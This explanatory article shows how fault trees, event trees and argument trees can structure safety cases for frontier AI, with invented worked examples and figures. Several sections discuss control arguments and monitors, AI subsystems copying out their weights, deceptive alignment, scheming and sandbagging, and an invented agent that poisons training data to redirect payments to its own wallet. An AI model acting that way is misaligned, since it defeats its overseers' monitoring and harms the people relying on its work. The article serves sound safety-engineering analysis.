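# Fault trees and event trees in AI developers' safety cases

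## What are safety cases, fault trees and event trees?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 some AI developers have adopted the idea for their most capable models. Fault trees and event trees come from the same industries and are diagrams of how a system could fail. Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from an accident to its causes, and an event tree to work forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes. Any safety case has to describe how the system could fail, and the trees are one way to do that.

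### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument is the set of claims that lead to the conclusion that the system meets the objective. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds.

Their sketch of a case for a general-purpose AI model fills in each part. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes the developer's own evaluations and a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system do harm. The scope specifies that anyone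 with a free account can use the model and that an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. It also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound for a real system.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more narrowly. It requires a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment window, the period for which the case claims to hold, is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Over a one-year window, that is ten thousand times the risk in the other sketch, although both concern disasters with deaths in the thousands. Both figures are only illustrations, but they differ so much that "safe enough" means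 very little until a developer writes the objective down.

A safety case also has to explain why following good practice, such as passing every recommended test, makes the risk acceptably low, rather than just record that the developer followed it. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction between a safety case and a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for managing risk across all its models. For example, the framework might forbid releasing models above some level of capability, and the safety case for a particular model would have to explain why staying below that level is enough.

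### From reactors to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required nuclear plants to obtain a licence before operating. The licence's standard conditions require a safety case, as Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and periodic review afterwards.

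Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later there was a toxic release at Seveso in Italy. By 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 men in 1988. Older regulation often prescribed precautions, whereas a safety case regime requires the operator to identify the hazards and defend its precautions to a regulator who can refuse permission.

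Wilkinson thought the main benefit of a safety case came from preparing it. He gave the example of a 1970s oil platform whose operator, while writing its safety case, discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on modifications.

Safety cases can also be done badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said the air force had outsourced that case to the original manufacturers, whose analysis left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. He still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Buhl and colleagues report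 that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies have tested this.

Safety cases spread to AI quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework both included them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think much was lost in the process. AI researchers tend to argue about a finished model at release, whereas safety engineers start a case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made over years, and not just because the test flights went well. The criticism also applies to fault trees and event trees, since an analyst who looks only at the finished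 model may leave out failures that began in training.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and identifies what could directly cause it. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at basic events, which are failures or conditions that need no further breakdown and can have their own probabilities.

Suppose that somebody is filling a bath, with the plug in, and that the top event is water spreading over the bathroom floor. A small fault tree might look like this:

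- **Water spreads over the floor** (top event), through an OR gate:
  - The supply pipe bursts (basic event)
  - The bath overflows, through an AND gate:
    - The overflow drain fails to carry water away (basic event)
    - Water keeps running into the bath, through an OR gate:
      - Somebody forgets the tap (basic event)
      - The tap sticks open (basic event)

The gates show how events combine. The event above an OR gate happens if any one of the events below it happens, so a burst pipe alone is enough to flood the floor. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. For example, the bath overflows only if water keeps running and the drain also fails.

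The analyst can use the gates to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are just enough to cause the top event. This tree has three: the burst pipe alone, the forgotten tap with the failed drain, and the stuck tap with the failed drain. A burst pipe and a forgotten tap would also wet the floor, but that combination is not minimal because the burst pipe is enough on its own.

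The list is useful even without numbers. A burst pipe is enough to wet the floor by itself, because the house has no safeguard to stop the water. The drain appears in both of the other sets, so a householder who keeps it clear closes both routes. The list can also make the design look safer than it is. In a hard-water area, limescale might both jam the tap and clog the drain, and the AND gate would offer less protection than it seems to. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail through one shared cause.

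NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) cautions that a fault tree includes only faults that contribute to its top event, and of those only the ones the analyst judges realistic. The bathroom tree leaves out scalding, which would need a different top event. It also leaves out a leaking roof, which belongs under this top event, because the analyst didn't think of it.

### Event trees and bow-ties

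An event tree starts with an initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. The analyst follows it through the safeguards in order, drawing one branch for each safeguard's success and another for its failure.

Suppose the initiating event is the water on the bathroom floor. The first safeguard is a water alarm. If it works, somebody wakes up and mops the floor. If it fails, the sealed flooring may still keep the water in the room. If the seal holds, the household finds a flooded bathroom in the morning, and if it leaks, the ceiling below is ruined. The tree therefore ends in three outcomes of very different severity. The probability on each branch must account for what happened earlier on the path, so the seal's probability of holding should be estimated for a floor that has had water standing on it all night.

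Water on the floor is both the top event of the fault tree and the initiating event of the event tree. A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at this shared event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left, such as the overflow drain, prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage if it happens.

The analyst has some choice about where to put the knot. Making the ruined ceiling the top event instead would move the failed alarm and the leaking seal into the fault tree, under an AND gate with the water on the floor. The conditions for a ruined ceiling would stay the same, but the analyst would lose the order of events and the two milder outcomes, which matter when deciding how to respond to a flood as well as how to avoid one.

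### Where the tree methods came from

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, although *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a product of the nuclear industry. Boeing was using it for civil aircraft a few years later. Event trees appeared in 1968, not yet under that name, when the UK Atomic Energy Authority assessed a reactor design.

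The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, combined the two methods. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale application of fault and event trees to the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study team had found that fault trees alone grew too large, so it split the analysis between the two methods. An event tree started with an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and set out the sequences in which the plant's safety systems might then work or fail. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability that a given system would fail when needed. By combining the probabilities along each path, the team could estimate how often a sequence would end in damage to the reactor core.

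An official review criticised the study but recommended that the commission use the tree methods more widely, and the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) was part of the response. NASA, however, relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to its own handbook, an early calculation had discouraged the agency by giving the Apollo missions an unacceptably low probability of success.

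### Two meanings of "decision tree"

In decision analysis, a decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance outcomes. The householder could draw a tree that branches first on whether to buy a water alarm and then on whether a flood happens, and compare the costs at the ends of the branches. An AI developer could compare a wide release, a limited release and no release in the same way. An event tree has no such choices, because the safeguards are already fixed and the tree branches only on whether they work.

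The phrase also covers a sequence of yes-or-no questions that selects which argument applies. The four kinds of safety argument in Clymer and colleagues could be arranged this way. The first question is whether the system could cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. If it could not, the developer argues from inability. If it could, the next question is whether control measures such as monitoring prevent it. If they do, the developer makes a control argument. If they are not enough, the developer might still argue that the system is trustworthy, meaning that it behaves as intended despite being able to do harm. If that fails, the developer can argue from deference, which appeals to the judgement of credible AI advisers. Such a tree needs no probabilities, and the developer still has to make the argument it selects.

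### Argument trees and failure trees

Safety engineers often draw the argument of a safety case as a tree too, which leads to confusion with fault trees and event trees. The usual format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A GSN diagram has a claim, called a goal, at the top and narrower claims beneath it. Boxes called strategies explain how the narrower claims support the broader one, and references to evidence go at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

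Their own example for AI begins with the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal they address two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it waits for a chance to pursue other aims. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue that the developer has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to each claim.

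An argument tree looks like a fault tree, but its lines show which claims support other claims. The lines in a failure tree, which may be a fault tree or an event tree, show which events cause other events. For example, "The plumber tested the pipe last month" belongs in an argument tree because it is a reason to believe that the floor will stay dry. If the plumber's report turns out to be forged, the argument loses its support, but the forgery doesn't make the floor wet. A burst pipe belongs in a failure tree because it does make the floor wet.

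A GSN diagram is easier to confuse with a fault tree when it includes probabilities. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to put a probability on each node of a GSN diagram and combine them into an overall estimate of risk. But the probability on a claim is the chance that the claim is true, while the probability on a basic event in a fault tree is the chance that the event happens. Strong doubt about whether the red team was thorough is a reason to distrust the conclusion, but it does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. An analyst can convert a GSN diagram into a fault tree, but has to restate the claims as events and rework the connections between them.

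Even experts can confuse fault trees with argument trees. In his 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he described its top goal, proving the system free of faults, as that of "the fault-tree analysis". That goal belongs to the argument tree. An analyst building a fault tree supposes that the accident has happened and looks for ways it could have come about. His warning does apply to GSN, because someone who starts from the conclusion that the system is safe may be tempted to collect only what supports it. Fault trees offer some protection against this habit, but an analyst can still fail to imagine a cause.

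A developer can use a GSN diagram and a fault tree in the same safety case. The diagram would contain the claim that the probability of the top event stays below the threshold throughout the deployment window. The fault tree would appear below that claim as evidence, alongside claims that the tree includes the causes that matter and that its probabilities have a sound basis.

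## How does a developer turn "safe to deploy" into a tree?

"Safe to deploy" describes a whole system over a period of time, but the top event of a fault tree has to be something particular that could happen. Clymer and colleagues set out six steps for making the claim more specific. They modelled the steps on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers start with the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and work upwards to the effects. A fault tree starts with the accident instead, but an analyst can use all six steps to build one.

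### From six steps to a tree

The developer first defines what it wants to deploy and where. Clymer and colleagues call the whole collection of AI models, other software and people the "macrosystem". Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The deployment decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat console. This step sets the boundary of the tree but produces no events. Because the contractors are part of the system, for example, the tree should include the possibility that one of them approves a dangerous output.

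In the second step, the developer replaces "the system won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as AI systems developing a weapon of mass destruction or a model's weights leaving the company's servers. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.) The top event is that any of these outcomes happens during the deployment window, so each outcome is a main branch under an OR gate. A tree that counts stolen weights as a failure overstates the risk of catastrophe, because the theft may not lead to one, but the analyst doesn't have to predict what the thief would do.

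In the third step, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, meaning the claims that don't depend on how the AI behaves. It might assume that outsiders cannot steal the weights without an AI system's help, or that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. The failure of each assumption is a basic event, or the top event of a sub-tree if the developer wants more detail. Outside auditors can test some of these assumptions by trying to break into the servers.

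The fourth step divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to study. A subsystem might be one copy of a model and the "watchdog" models that monitor its outputs. In the fifth step, the developer looks for ways a subsystem could cause each unacceptable outcome on its own. Clymer and colleagues split this risk into two conditions joined by an AND gate. At least one competent attempt must occur during the deployment window, and an attempt must succeed before the developer catches one. The second condition is needed because developers react to failed attempts. In the simplest example, the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt, so a formula that treats every subsystem as a separate and equal chance of disaster would be wrong.

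The sixth step covers outcomes that subsystems could cause together. Many AI systems might launch cyberattacks at once, leaving the developer no time to respond. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop working. A large group might pool its knowledge and design a weapon that none could design alone. These possibilities need their own branch because an analyst who examines one subsystem at a time is unlikely to notice them.

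The part of the tree for stolen weights would then look something like this:

- **The model's weights leave the developer's servers**, through an OR gate:
  - Outsiders steal the weights without help from an AI system (basic event, from the third step)
  - One subsystem copies the weights out, with or without a user's help, through an AND gate (from the fifth step):
    - A subsystem makes a competent attempt
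    - An attempt succeeds before the developer catches one
  - Several subsystems copy the weights out together (from the sixth step)

The analyst has worked down from the outcomes in the second step and up from the subsystems in the fifth and sixth steps, and the two parts of the tree may not connect. If a subsystem can misbehave in a way that leads to none of the listed outcomes, either the misbehaviour is tolerable or the list is missing an outcome.

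### How claims become gates

A developer that has already written an argument for safety can also convert the argument's claims into failures. If the argument requires claims A and B to both hold, it breaks down when either is false, so the fault tree joins "A fails" and "B fails" with an OR gate. If either claim would be enough alone, the argument breaks down only when both are false, so the two failures go under an AND gate. This swap of "and" and "or" is known as De Morgan's law.

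*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of claims that must all hold. The template is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and it sits inside a larger safety case that divides the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and makes a claim about each. In a fault tree, the domains would go under an OR gate. The template also includes a side-claim that the division is adequate, meaning that no major domain is missing and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. The first part of this side-claim converts into an event, namely harm in a domain that nobody listed. The second part is a claim about the probability of the top event, so the developer has to check it by calculating that probability.

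Clymer and colleagues give a short argument that mixes the two connections. An AI system is likely to be safe, they suggest, if it cannot replicate autonomously, or if the developer has secured its weights and also monitors its actions on the server well enough. Turned into failures, the argument looks like this:

- **The system causes a catastrophe**, through an AND gate:
  - The system can replicate autonomously
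  - The developer fails to contain it, through an OR gate:
    - The weights are not secure
    - Monitoring misses a dangerous action on the server

The tree has two minimal cut sets. One combines the ability to replicate with insecure weights, and the other combines it with a lapse in monitoring. As long as there is good evidence that the system can't replicate, no single failure leads to the top event. But if the next version of the model can replicate, either insecure weights or a lapse in monitoring is enough by itself, even though the tree still has an AND gate at the top.

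Clymer and colleagues offer conditions under which a system is likely to be safe, but they do not claim that a catastrophe follows whenever the conditions fail. A system that can replicate might sit on badly secured servers for a year and do nothing. A tree that an analyst makes by reversing the claims will therefore tend to overstate the risk. Its result is useful as an upper limit only if the original conditions guarantee safety. If a user could get instructions for a biological weapon from a well-guarded and well-monitored model, the tree would leave out a route to catastrophe, and the true risk could be above the supposed limit.

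A developer can also easily put safeguard failures under the wrong gate. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer cannot test for a type of cyberattack that nobody has invented yet. They rely instead on monitoring for new attacks after release, a procedure for revising the safety case when one appears, and an effective response. The failures of these three stages belong under an OR gate because each stage depends on the one before. If the monitoring misses an attack, nobody revises the safety case or responds. An AND gate would wrongly treat the stages as three layers of protection, any one of which could prevent the harm alone. Adding another stage to the chain would create another way for it to fail.

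Some parts of a safety case should not go into the tree. Goemans and colleagues recommend listing "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support a claim, such as test tasks that were too unlike real hacking. This is a reason to doubt the probability that the developer puts on an event, but it is not a cause of the accident.

### Choosing an argument

For each unacceptable outcome, the developer also has to decide how to argue that it won't happen. The developer works through a decision tree of four categories of argument, starting with inability, then control, trustworthiness and deference. Clymer and colleagues illustrate these with a robber who might steal a diamond. The inability argument is that the robber is a baby who can't walk, and the control argument is that the robber is in jail. The trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond but is strongly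 committed to obeying the law. In the deference example, the owner hires a security firm and accepts its manager's word that the diamond is safe. A developer that can make none of the four arguments has no safety case for that outcome, and has to change the system or the deployment.

All of these arguments are hard to make. For an inability argument, a red team lists ways to cause the outcome and designs harmless "proxy tasks" that should be easier than the real thing. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the training would have revealed the ability, that the model won't acquire it during the deployment window, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as the people and AI systems it stands in for. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, so a fault tree would put their failures under an OR gate.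 In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands the model.

They are more sceptical of deference, which they describe as AI guarding AI. An adviser trained on the same data as the system it assesses may have the same blind spots. The developer also still needs a trustworthiness argument, but for the adviser, which may or may not be easier to assess than the original system.

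A developer can use different arguments for different branches. If a model is very poor at biology but good at hacking, the developer could use an inability argument for biological weapons but would need another argument for cyberattacks. The choice will also change as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mainly on inability at first, then on control and trustworthiness, and eventually on deference.

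The decision tree stops at the first argument that works, but the fault tree should include the others too. If a developer leaves out its safeguards because tests show that its model can't help with an attack, it has no estimate of what happens if the tests were wrong. When the model's ability and the failure of the safeguards are both under an AND gate, the attack requires both. Stolen weights are an exception, because a thief can switch off the developer's safeguards and retrain the model to misbehave, which defeats the control and trustworthiness arguments together. Theft therefore needs its own path to the top event and should not count as one more safeguard failure.

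### Three arguments about scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply similar arguments to one threat. They define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They suggest that a safety case should show that the following probability is low:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes the outcome, given that it schemes)

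In fault tree terms, this is an AND gate with three conditions below it. No probability is greater than 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If a developer shows that one factor is below 1%, the risk from scheming is below 1%, even if the other two are close to 100%. Balesni and colleagues use the formula mainly to track which part of the risk each argument reduces. They don't insist on actual numbers, since they think present methods would produce badly calibrated ones.

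| Argument | Factor it reduces | Main evidence | An assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The system can scheme | The system fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires | A system without this reasoning cannot cause the outcome |
| Harm inability | It causes the outcome, given that it schemes | The system fails tests of harmful abilities, such as sabotage, with no safeguards in place | The tests cover every ability that matters |
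| Harm control | It causes the outcome, given that it schemes | A red team that plays the part of a scheming system cannot defeat the safeguards | The red team is better at this than the system would be |

Somebody might train a model to plant flaws in important software even though the model could never have thought of the plan itself. The model could then do the damage without being able to scheme, which weakens the assumption behind scheming inability. A fault tree would need a separate branch for this route beside the AND gate, with an OR gate above both.

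All three arguments also depend on the tests bringing out the system's full abilities. A system that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear unable to scheme or to do harm, and could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The three arguments together therefore provide less protection than three independent ones would.

Two further arguments concern the middle factor, whether a system that can scheme will do so. The developer might argue that its evaluations would catch a scheming system before release, or that its training methods are unlikely to produce one. Balesni and colleagues treat these arguments only as support, because they consider the science too immature for a safety case to rest on it.

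An invented deployment illustrates the arguments. An AI agent works inside an AI company, where it prepares training data for other models. It might tamper with the data so that, for example, a model that copies invoices into spreadsheets redirects payments to a cryptocurrency wallet the agent controls. The developer first tries to argue scheming inability, but the agent does well on most tests of openly visible scheming reasoning, and staff won't always be watching. The developer then tries to argue harm inability, but when testers instruct the agent to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time.

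That leaves control, where the red team defeats two sets of safeguards before the company accepts a third. Under the third set, the agent has roughly a 0.75% chance of carrying out an attack without getting caught. Software flags suspicious work, and people review whatever it flags. An attack gets through if the software misses it or the reviewers wrongly clear it, so another OR gate joins these two failures.

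The developer assumes that the agent is trying to attack, which in effect sets the first two factors to 1, so the 0.75% is an estimate of the third factor only. If the agent is unlikely to scheme, the true risk is much lower, but the developer has no good way to show how much lower. As supporting evidence, it tests the agent in 1,000 staged situations that would tempt a scheming system to misbehave, but it doesn't lower the 0.75% based on the results. That seems right, because a careful schemer might behave well in all 1,000 situations.

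### The tree as evidence

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, regard safety cases and risk models as complementary. In their view, safety cases were never meant to cover every risk or to estimate probabilities. A risk model, such as a fault tree, can supply causal pathways and estimates of likelihood and severity, which the safety case uses as evidence in an argument about whether to deploy. They report that experts have not agreed on whether fault trees, event trees or some other type of model suits a given AI risk. A developer that relies on a fault tree should therefore explain in the safety case why it chose one.

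Because of this division of labour, a tree that a developer makes by converting claims can be poor evidence that the argument is complete. If every event in the tree is the opposite of a claim in the argument, the tree contains only the failures that the argument already addresses. It can still help the developer calculate the risk or find a weak point. To test completeness, somebody has to build a second tree from the top event downwards without consulting the argument. When the developer compares the two trees, an event that appears only in the second may point to a gap in the safety case.

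An outside team would be a sensible choice for this work. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar, a "risk case" in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous while the developer argues that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected them. McDermid and colleagues think the adversarial arrangement could have considerable merit for advanced AI because the subject is so uncertain. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both of these last two papers, so even specialists who work together evidently haven't settled the question. The objection to replacing safety cases is a weak argument against an independent fault tree, which would leave the safety case in place.

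### Can a fault tree include failures in development?

Feakins and colleagues would say that a developer who follows the six steps starts too late. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy, and mention only briefly that developers could adapt their framework to deciding whether to continue training. For Feakins and colleagues, this separates stages that belong together. An argument that consists of test results leaves out decisions the developer made before anybody tested the finished model, such as what to exclude from the training data, how to train the model and whether to use a design that makes its reasoning harder to read.

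The criticism applies to some AI papers more than others. Goemans and colleagues also write mainly about deployment, but they say earlier decisions matter. Balesni and colleagues consider the system's whole lifecycle, because a scheming model could do damage inside the company before release. One of their supporting arguments is about training, but they give it a minor role because researchers know too little about which training methods lead to scheming. Engineers can defend a jet engine's design partly because they know how its parts fail. AI developers could include more about design in their safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues want, but for some hazards the evidence would be weak.

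Feakins and colleagues analyze two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons, and their work indicates what a fuller account might contain. Their basic analysis of the weapons hazard begins with the training data, from which a model can learn about such weapons. The dataset is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant, so the developer trains the model further on human feedback, which makes harmful answers less likely. Some would still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and someone in the company has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

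Anyone turning their GSN diagram into a fault tree would have to choose the gates carefully. The diagram presents the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards as claims that together support the conclusion. Read literally, that means every claim must hold, so the conversion rule would put the controls' failures under an OR gate. But if a filter at deployment would stop a harmful answer even when the training had failed, those two failures belong under an AND gate. A GSN diagram doesn't usually show which gate is right, so the developer has to say, for each control, what would happen if it failed and the others worked.

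A simple tree for part of the weapons hazard might combine both stages:

- **The model gives a user workable instructions for a chemical weapon**, through an AND gate:
  - The model knows how to make the weapon, through an OR gate:
    - The developer's data filter misses documents that explain it (development)
    - The model works it out from ordinary chemistry (development)
  - Safety training fails to make the model refuse the request (development)
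  - The output filter lets the answer through (deployment)

Most of these events happen before release, which the method allows. Engineers in other industries already use fault trees during design. McDermid and colleagues describe how an analysis leads to "derived safety requirements", such as a backup for a critical part, and how designers try to ensure that no single failure can cause a hazard. They also recommend looking for shared causes of failure in the development process. For AI, the most obvious shared cause is training data, since two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar weaknesses. A developer that drew the tree above before training could see that the output filter is the last safeguard, and might improve the data filter while it still can.

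Development failures differ from a pipe that might burst next month because, by the time of release, the safety training has either worked or it hasn't. The probability in the tree reflects the developer's uncertainty about whether it worked, and testing the finished model is one of the best ways to reduce that uncertainty. A fault tree that includes development therefore still needs the deployment tests that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient on their own.

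The tree is harder to draw before training starts. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and on techniques such as fault tree analysis to identify hazards in advance. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An early tree can include a faulty data filter, but not an ability that nobody expected. It's also hard to say with much confidence how many documents the filter would have to miss to make the model dangerous. The developer would have to revise the tree after each stage of training, and by then some of the design choices would be expensive to reverse.

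Some of Feakins and colleagues' concerns are not failures in this sense. Managers may knowingly choose a more capable design with less readable reasoning. That choice belongs in a decision tree, where they can compare it with the alternatives. A poor safety culture is a kind of failure, but it makes careless filtering, rushed testing and ignored alarms all more likely. An analyst who drew it as a single basic event under one gate would miss most of the damage it does.

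## How is the probability of the top event worked out, and from what evidence?

To calculate the probability of a top event, an analyst estimates the probability of each basic event and combines the estimates according to the gates. Finding evidence for the estimates takes much longer than the arithmetic, and the result can't be more reliable than the estimates. An invented deployment, with invented figures, can illustrate both steps.

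### An invented deployment

A developer wants to offer a model to the public for one year while keeping the weights on its own servers. The top event is that, during that year, the hosted model or a stolen copy of it gives decisive help to a catastrophic act, meaning help without which the act would have failed.

The developer has three safeguards against malicious users. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. An output filter, a separate program, blocks dangerous answers the model gives anyway. Staff review suspicious accounts and close them. A thief with a copy of the weights can avoid all three.

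- **The model gives decisive help to a catastrophic act within one year** (top event), through an AND gate:
  - C: The model is capable of such help (0.5)
  - Somebody is in a position to get that help, through an OR gate:
    - A user gets past the safeguards on the hosted model, through an AND gate:
      - M: A competent malicious user tries (0.2)
      - F1: Refusal training fails (0.1)
      - F2: Output filtering fails (0.05)
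      - F3: Account review fails (0.2)
    - W: Thieves steal the weights and misuse them (0.0002)

The safeguard probabilities apply to a malicious user's whole effort, not to a single message. Suppose refusal training fails on one dangerous request in a thousand. A user who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent chance of working, has about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer. A safeguard that looks nearly perfect in single-message tests can therefore have an F1 of about 0.1.

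### From basic events to a total

The tree has two minimal cut sets. {C, M, F1, F2, F3} is a successful attack through the hosted service, and {C, W} is a successful attack with stolen weights. If the events are independent, which is a doubtful assumption for safeguards, the analyst can multiply the probabilities within each set:

P(C, M, F1, F2, F3) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001

P(C, W) = 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001

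The sum is 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. It is slightly too high, because it counts the case in which both attacks succeed twice. The exact formula removes the double counting:

P(top event) = P(C) × [1 − (1 − P(M) × P(F1) × P(F2) × P(F3)) × (1 − P(W))]

= 0.5 × [1 − 0.9998 × 0.9998] = 0.00019998

The difference is one part in ten thousand, so the sum is good enough here. It is also cautious, because it overestimates the probability of the top event. The sum is useless when the events are likely, since two cut sets with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 would add up to more than 1.

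C appears only once in the exact formula, although it belongs to both cut sets. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, likewise directly calculate a step that several attack paths share, instead of treating the paths as separate chances. Treating the cut sets as independent would hardly change the result with the figures above, but the error can be large. If both attacks were certain to get through, the top event would have a probability of 0.5, because it would depend only on whether the model was capable, but assuming independence would give 0.75.

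The analyst can also work out what share of the total comes from cut sets containing a given event. The shares for all the events add up to more than 100% because every cut set contains several events.

| Event | Probability | Share of the total | Total if the event were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the model is capable | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0004 |
| M: a competent malicious user tries | 0.2 | 50% | 0.0006 |
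| F1: refusal training fails | 0.1 | 50% | 0.0011 |
| F2: output filtering fails | 0.05 | 50% | 0.0021 |
| F3: account review fails | 0.2 | 50% | 0.0006 |
| W: thieves steal and misuse the weights | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.5 |

Five of the events have the same share but differ in the last column. The total would rise about tenfold without the output filter but only threefold without account review. The developer depends most on the security of its weights, because no other safeguard keeps a thief from getting a capable model.

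Evidence about C affects both cut sets. If tests convinced the developer that C was only 0.001, the total would fall to 0.0000004. Perfect safeguards on the hosted service would only halve the original total, to 0.0001, because they do nothing about theft. This difference is a reason to use an inability argument, provided that the developer can find evidence strong enough to support such a low figure for C.

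### The same attack as an event tree

The first cut set can also be an event tree, with the malicious user's attempt as the initiating event. The tree has five outcomes:

- Refusal training stops the user: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Refusal training fails, but the filter blocks the answers: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019
- Refusal training and the filter fail, but staff close the account in time: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0008
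- All three safeguards fail, but the model isn't capable of decisive help: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001
- All three safeguards fail and the model gives decisive help: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001

The probabilities of the outcomes add up to 0.2, the probability of an attempt. The last outcome has the same probability as the cut set because both involve the same events with the same probabilities.

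In the event tree, a competent attack reaches account review with a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or once in a thousand such years, so the developer will almost certainly never learn from real attacks whether its reviewers miss one attacker in five. To learn anything about F3, it has to stage attacks and hope that the reviewers treat them like real ones.

### Uncertainty about facts and about chance

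C comes last in the event tree but, like the success of safety training, it is already fixed by the time of release, and the 0.5 describes the developer's uncertainty about it. M is still open. Nobody has yet decided whether to attack the service next year, so even a developer who knew everything about its model couldn't look up the answer. Statisticians call uncertainty about facts "epistemic" and uncertainty about chance "aleatory".

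The total of 0.0002 is therefore an average of two possible risks, about 0.0004 if the model is capable and zero if it isn't. With better tests, the developer can find out which of the two is closer to the truth. Testing the model won't show whether somebody will attack, but the developer might make an attack less likely by checking customers' identities.

### Setting the total against a threshold

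Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk is 0.1%, or 0.001, over the deployment window. The developer can draw a decision tree with a branch for each choice and compare the results with this threshold:

| Choice | Probability of the top event | Below 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| Release with all three safeguards | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Release without account review | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Release without output filtering | 0.0021 | No |
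| Keep the model for internal use | 0.0001 | Yes |

The figure for internal use isn't zero because someone could still steal the weights. It leaves out misuse by employees, which would need its own branch.

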